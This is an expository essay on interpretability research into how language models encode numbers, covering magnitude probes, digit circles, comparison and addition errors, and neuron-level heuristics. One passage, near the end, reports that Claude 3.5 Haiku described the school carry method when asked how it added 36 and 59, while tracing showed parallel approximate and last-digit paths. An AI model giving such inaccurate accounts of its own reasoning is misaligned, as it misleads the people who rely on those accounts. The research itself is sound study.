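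A fair comparison would give both edits the same kind of target and measure how far the model's answers are from it. For example, if an edit along the magnitude direction is meant to turn 570 into 800, one could count the answers between 720 and 880. For this direction, Zhu and colleagues' failed attempt to set an exact value comes closest to such a test. The model kept its original answer, so the most likely response in the opening thought experiment is still 570, at least for an edit of natural size. However, their attempt targeted the model's answer rather than an input number, and a question about rough size might give a different result.

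The effects may be modest because a model holds the same number in more than one form, so that an edit to one form conflicts with the others. For example, reversing the hundreds digit of 570 gives 070 on the circle, but a separate magnitude direction would still indicate about 570. Later layers may also undo a change, which Zhu and colleagues suggest as a reason they had to steer several layers at once.

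An edit can also fail because it uses the wrong coordinates. Juan and colleagues found that a subspace learned from text problems worked only partly on the same problems shown as images, and vice versa. On average, the transferred subspace recovered 53 percent of the effect of one learned for the new format. Rotating and rescaling the changes to fit the new format raised this to 91 percent. A weak result from one fitted direction is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't use magnitude.

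Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by editing the magnitude direction alone, all the periodic components alone, and both together, keeping each change to a size that occurs naturally in the model's activations. If the model uses both, the combined edit should succeed far more often than either edit alone. If it uses only the circles, the combined edit should succeed about as often as editing the periodic components alone. Repeating the edits on copying, comparison and addition would show whether the model's reliance on each form depends on the task, as GPT-J's results for division suggest.

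## What the probes predict about comparison, estimation and exact arithmetic

If a model relied only on a noisy estimate of size, it would confuse nearby numbers, and its wrong answers would be close to the right value. If it relied only on separate digits, it would sometimes get one digit wrong, so its answers would be off by 10 or 100 as easily as by 1. Most of Llama 3 8B's mistakes are of the second kind, but studies of how models add suggest that models combine a rough estimate of size with exact digits.

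The mistakes in these experiments come from small or older models, so they don't measure how often current frontier systems get such questions wrong.

### Comparing numbers that differ in one digit

Levy and Geva tested Llama 3 8B on pairs of numbers below 1,000 that differ in a single digit, such as 121 and 171. They used about 4,500 pairs for each decimal place and had the model complete a sentence with the larger number. The table compares the model's accuracy with what one would expect from two magnitude readings alone. The expected figures assume normally distributed errors and the median error of 2.3 percent that the best probe had on Mistral 7B.

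| Digit that differs | Example | Expected from magnitude | Llama 3 8B, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 570, 574 | 56% | 94% |
| Tens | 530, 570 | 94% | 97% |
| Hundreds | 170, 570 | over 99.9% | 92% |

A more precise reading would not remove the mismatch. Any reading that ranks 570 and 574 correctly 94 percent of the time would almost never fail on the other two examples, yet the model made more mistakes on the hundreds than on the units. Levy and Geva conclude that closeness in value has no significant effect on the model's mistakes.

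A simple digit code doesn't fit perfectly either. Suppose a model reads each digit separately and occasionally replaces one with a random digit. It would make nearly four times as many mistakes when the numbers first differ in the units as when they differ in the hundreds, because misreading a shared digit further to the left can also reverse the order. To be equally accurate at every place, the model would have to treat shared digits as equal even when it misreads them. Some mistakes may also come from a bias toward the first or second option, which would affect all three places equally.

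*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* cites evidence that people process tens and units separately when they compare two-digit numbers. They are slower with 47 and 62 than with 42 and 57, although both pairs are 15 apart, because in the first pair the smaller number has the larger last digit. This suggests a sharper test for models, since a model that compares digits separately should make more mistakes on pairs like 47 and 62.

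Closeness does affect accuracy when models compare things whose order they learned in training, such as cities by population. *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (2026) tested 22 open models on five such properties. In 82 of the 110 combinations of model and property, the model was more accurate on items six ranks apart than on neighbours. When the models had to learn the order from the prompt, 15 of the 22 were instead more accurate on neighbours. Whether close pairs are harder therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

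### Adding several numbers

Levy and Geva also gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. If the errors were spread smoothly around the right answer, only about one in ten would be a multiple of 10. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80 percent of the wrong answers had just one wrong digit, often not the last. Llama 3 writes each of these totals as a single token, so the errors can't come from writing the digits one at a time.

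GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, made the same kind of mistake on sums of 15 numbers (20 according to the paper's main text). Most of its errors were multiples of 10. With longer numbers, it also made errors that were multiples of 100 and 1,000.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 XL from random weights. It had no periodic features, and its answers were often off by one, as one would expect from a magnitude code.

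An error of 10 or 100 can come from a forgotten carry as well as from a misread digit. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) separates failures to represent a number from failures to execute a procedure, and a forgotten carry is a failure of the second kind. For example, 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, but forgetting the carry from the units gives 813, and forgetting the carry from the tens gives 733.

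Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that many addition errors come from such a procedure, in which models look only one digit ahead for carries. A model that writes a sum from left to right has to know whether later digits will produce a carry. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, which suggests no carry into the hundreds, but the units add up to 12, which raises the tens to 10. Looking one digit ahead therefore gives 302 instead of 402. The rule works fairly well for two numbers but fails more often for several, where carries are more complicated.

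Llama 3 8B can't make this exact mistake on totals below 1,000, because it doesn't write them digit by digit. But any method that adds columns separately can lose a carry. The errors in sums therefore show that some part of the process works by digits, but not whether they arise in the representation of the inputs or in the calculation. The comparison task gives clearer evidence on this point because it involves no carries.

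Kadlčík and colleagues tested more directly whether badly represented numbers cause errors. They gave models sums of two numbers below 500, which most handled well. OLMo 2 1B got 22 percent wrong and Llama 3 1B got 2.6 percent wrong, but models with at least 13 billion parameters got at most 0.21 percent wrong. They then calculated what share of each model's errors involved a number that their sinusoidal probe had misread from the embedding. This share ranged from 1.2 percent in Llama 3 3B to 41 percent in OLMo 2 13B.

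These shares need a baseline, because if a probe misreads many numbers, those numbers will appear in many errors by chance. One can calculate the baseline for Llama 3 1B, where the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. Of these, only the number 4 could occur in the addition problems. It occurs in 0.4 percent of them but in 4.6 percent of the errors, more than ten times the share expected by chance. Subtraction, where 977 and 999 could also occur, showed no such excess, with the misread numbers appearing in about 0.6 percent of the problems and 0.4 percent of the errors.

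The researchers also adjusted the four embeddings until the probe decoded them correctly. This reduced the error rate from 17.6 to 13.0 percent in additions involving one of the four numbers, and from 8.5 to 7.7 percent in multiplications. So an embedding that departs from the periodic pattern can contribute to errors, although about three quarters of the addition errors remained after the adjustment.

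### What the probe recovers and what the model answers

When a model answers a comparison wrongly, its hidden states may still contain the right answer. Yuchi and colleagues tested this with their mixed-notation questions, such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger. They trained a linear classifier at the last token of the question to predict which number is larger, and they also asked the models for the answer, with one solved example in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of 1,600 new questions that the classifier and the models each got right. Its last two columns give the models' accuracy after two kinds of further training.

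| Model | Probe | Answers | Answers after fine-tuning | With probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 95.6 | 57.8 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 97.4 | 64.2 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 98.4 | 50.8 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 94.8 | 55.1 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 96.4 | 50.0 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 93.5 | 53.4 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 98.9 | 70.0 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
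| Average | 96.4 | 57.3 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

Without extra training, the larger GPT-4.1 answered 94.2 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation, so the difficulty comes from mixing notations.

The probe's accuracy requires less precision than it may seem to. If both numbers have the same length and all first digits are equally common, comparing only the first digits and guessing when they match is correct 94.4 percent of the time. Comparing the first two digits in the same way is correct 99.4 percent of the time.

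The probe might also make the comparison itself. If a hidden state contains the logarithms of both numbers along different directions, a weighted sum can subtract one from the other, and the sign of the result shows which number is larger. Yuchi and colleagues found that in four of the seven models, the classifier was much more accurate on close pairs than a probe for the size of the ratio. This is some evidence that those models make the comparison internally, as the researchers presume.

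The two columns also differ in training, since the probe learned from 8,000 labelled questions while the model had a single example. Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a specific task, raised the average accuracy of the answers to 91.6 percent with the same 8,000 questions, closing almost nine tenths of the gap. In Llama 3.1, the answers became more accurate than the probe had been.

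Two of the lowest scores reflect the prompt more than the numbers being compared. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always gave the second number, regardless of the values. When the researchers swapped the two numbers in the solved example, Llama 2 always chose the other position, and Mistral showed a weaker tendency to do the same. The researchers suggest that the models copied the position of the correct answer in the example, but the original example, as printed in the paper, has the correct answer first. When a model always picks the same position, a score of 50 percent doesn't show whether it can compare numbers.

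Five examples with the answer in alternating positions removed this bias from Llama 2, Mistral and OLMo 2, and improved every model. But the small models still did no better than chance on numbers within about 7 percent of each other, while GPT-4.1 got 75 to 85 percent of such pairs right. A noisy magnitude code would explain this trouble with close pairs. So would comparing first digits, because numbers that close usually begin with the same digit.

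*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) reports a similar gap without using a trained probe. It compares models' direct judgments about pairs of entities with the judgments implied by their own numerical knowledge of each entity. The numerical knowledge gave the right order substantially more often, and the smallest models' direct judgments were barely better than chance. The paper concludes that models rely on shortcuts when they compare entities. The result makes it more plausible that a model can contain the information for a comparison and still answer wrongly.

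### Fine-tuning with a probe loss

Yuchi and colleagues then asked whether improving the internal representation would improve the answers. Across the seven models, answers were more accurate where probes did better in the first three layers. That correlation is hard to interpret, since two of the seven models were ignoring the numbers. For a causal test, they fine-tuned each model on a combined loss:

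total loss = language-model loss + β · probe loss

The first loss term penalises wrong answers in the text. The second penalises wrong numbers picked by a linear classifier attached nine tenths of the way through the layers. Training adjusts the classifier and the model together, so it also changes the hidden states in earlier layers. The weight β was 0.02.

The extra term raised average accuracy from 91.6 percent with ordinary fine-tuning to 94.8 percent, removing 38 percent of the remaining errors. (The paper's abstract describes this 3.22-point gain as one over the base models, but its results give it as the gain over ordinary fine-tuning.) About half of the average gain comes from one model, the DeepSeek distillation of Qwen, which improved by 11 points. Llama 3.1 answered 10 fewer of the 1,600 questions correctly.

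The researchers conclude that better internal knowledge causes better answers. But the classifier is trained to predict which number is larger, and that is also the answer the model has to give. The probe loss may therefore help just by training the model on the answer in its internal states as well as its output. Adding a loss for the magnitude probe, which should have made the readings of individual numbers more accurate, brought no improvement. The researchers presume that those readings were already accurate enough. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that a more precise magnitude direction makes a model better at comparison.

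They acknowledge several other limits. They did not change any hidden states while a model was answering, so they can't say how the models use the information. All the questions followed one template, none had negative exponents, and the solved examples included no close pairs. The numbers also had no units, so the questions did not test comparisons such as 5 miles with 50 metres, where the smaller number is the larger distance.

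### Rough size and exact digits in one calculation

Several studies of addition have found that models use both kinds of information. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 XL on addition and converted the hidden state after each layer into a provisional answer. Between layers 20 and 30 of 48, this answer was rarely correct but often within 10 of the correct sum, and later layers refined it.

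The MLPs mainly supplied the long waves, which favour numbers near the answer, and attention mainly supplied the short ones, which favour numbers with the right remainder. Removing the long waves from the attention outputs or the short waves from the MLP outputs did not harm performance.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a similar mixture in individual neurons. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J without any fine-tuning on arithmetic. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, about 200 neurons per layer in the second half of the model, or 1.5 percent, were enough to account for most of its performance on a given operation. They plotted the activity of each neuron for all pairs of inputs and matched the plots to simple rules. These are the main types:

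- range: an input or the answer lies between two limits, such as 150 and 180
- remainder: an input or the answer has a certain remainder, such as being even
- digit pattern: an input or the answer has certain digits, such as 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place

For the problem 226 − 68, one neuron becomes active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other properties of the problem, such as the first number being even. Together, these small contributions make 158 the highest-scoring answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. Range rules depend only on rough size, while two other types of rule depend on remainders or digits.

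Researchers matched 91 percent of the important neurons to at least one rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the problems it applies to fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy on other problems fell less. The remaining accuracy is consistent with each answer depending on several rules.

The heuristics also offer an explanation for wrong answers. Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but together these neurons raised the score of the correct answer slightly less. Since the researchers defined the rules by inspecting plots, the categories may partly reflect what people find easy to recognise. All four models have single tokens for multi-digit whole numbers, and the researchers caution that models with one token per digit might work differently.

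Anthropic's researchers arrived at a similar picture for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, imitated the model's MLPs with a more interpretable replacement, whose parts they call features. They then traced how the features influence each other and the answer. For 36 + 59, two paths run in parallel:

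- Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. The second path works like a memorised addition table for single digits.

Interventions on the original model partly confirm this account. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model output 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model output 91. Suppressing the rough features left the last-digit path intact.

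The model also uses this table outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature for 6 + 9 helps the model predict the year 1995, because the year before the journal's first volume ends in 9. Replacing that feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

A model's own explanation is a poor guide to this process. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1, but they found the same parallel paths in that conversation as in the plain problem. Their own method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

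Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition in terms of the helix instead of individual features. In their "Clock" algorithm, a model combines the helices of the two inputs into a helix for the sum. On the circle with period 10, this means adding angles. A final 6 is at 216° and a final 9 is at 324°. They add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. The linear part of the helix can supply the rough total. This description is compatible with the heuristics, because a neuron that responds to one stretch of a circle will respond to one set of last digits. Nikankin and colleagues still consider periodic features only part of the mechanism.

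### Errors of 10 from a rough estimate

Combining rough size with exact last digits can also produce the errors that Levy and Geva take as evidence for a digit code. If the last digit is exact, the estimate of size has to be within 5 of the true value to give the right answer. If it misses by slightly more, the answer will be off by exactly 10. With normally distributed errors and a median error of 2.3 percent, the estimate is close enough about 88 percent of the time for a total of 95, but only about 21 percent of the time for 570. If the last two digits are exact, the estimate only has to be within 50, which happens about 99 percent of the time for 570, and the remaining mistakes would be off by 100.

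The sizes of the errors could help distinguish the explanations. Combining a poor estimate with an exact last digit should produce errors of 10 much more often than errors of 50, whereas replacing the tens digit with a random one would make an error of 50 about as likely as any other. A lost carry also tends to cause errors that are small multiples of 10 or 100, so an experiment would need some sums without carries.

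The parallel paths only partly reconcile the two codes, because they show that models use rough size when they add, but not that this size comes from a single magnitude direction. Range neurons and features for sums "near 92" respond most strongly to a limited range of numbers, while the projection onto a magnitude direction rises steadily with the number. A linear probe could still recover size from a weighted sum of these responses, as it can from digit circles, even if the model never computes that sum itself.
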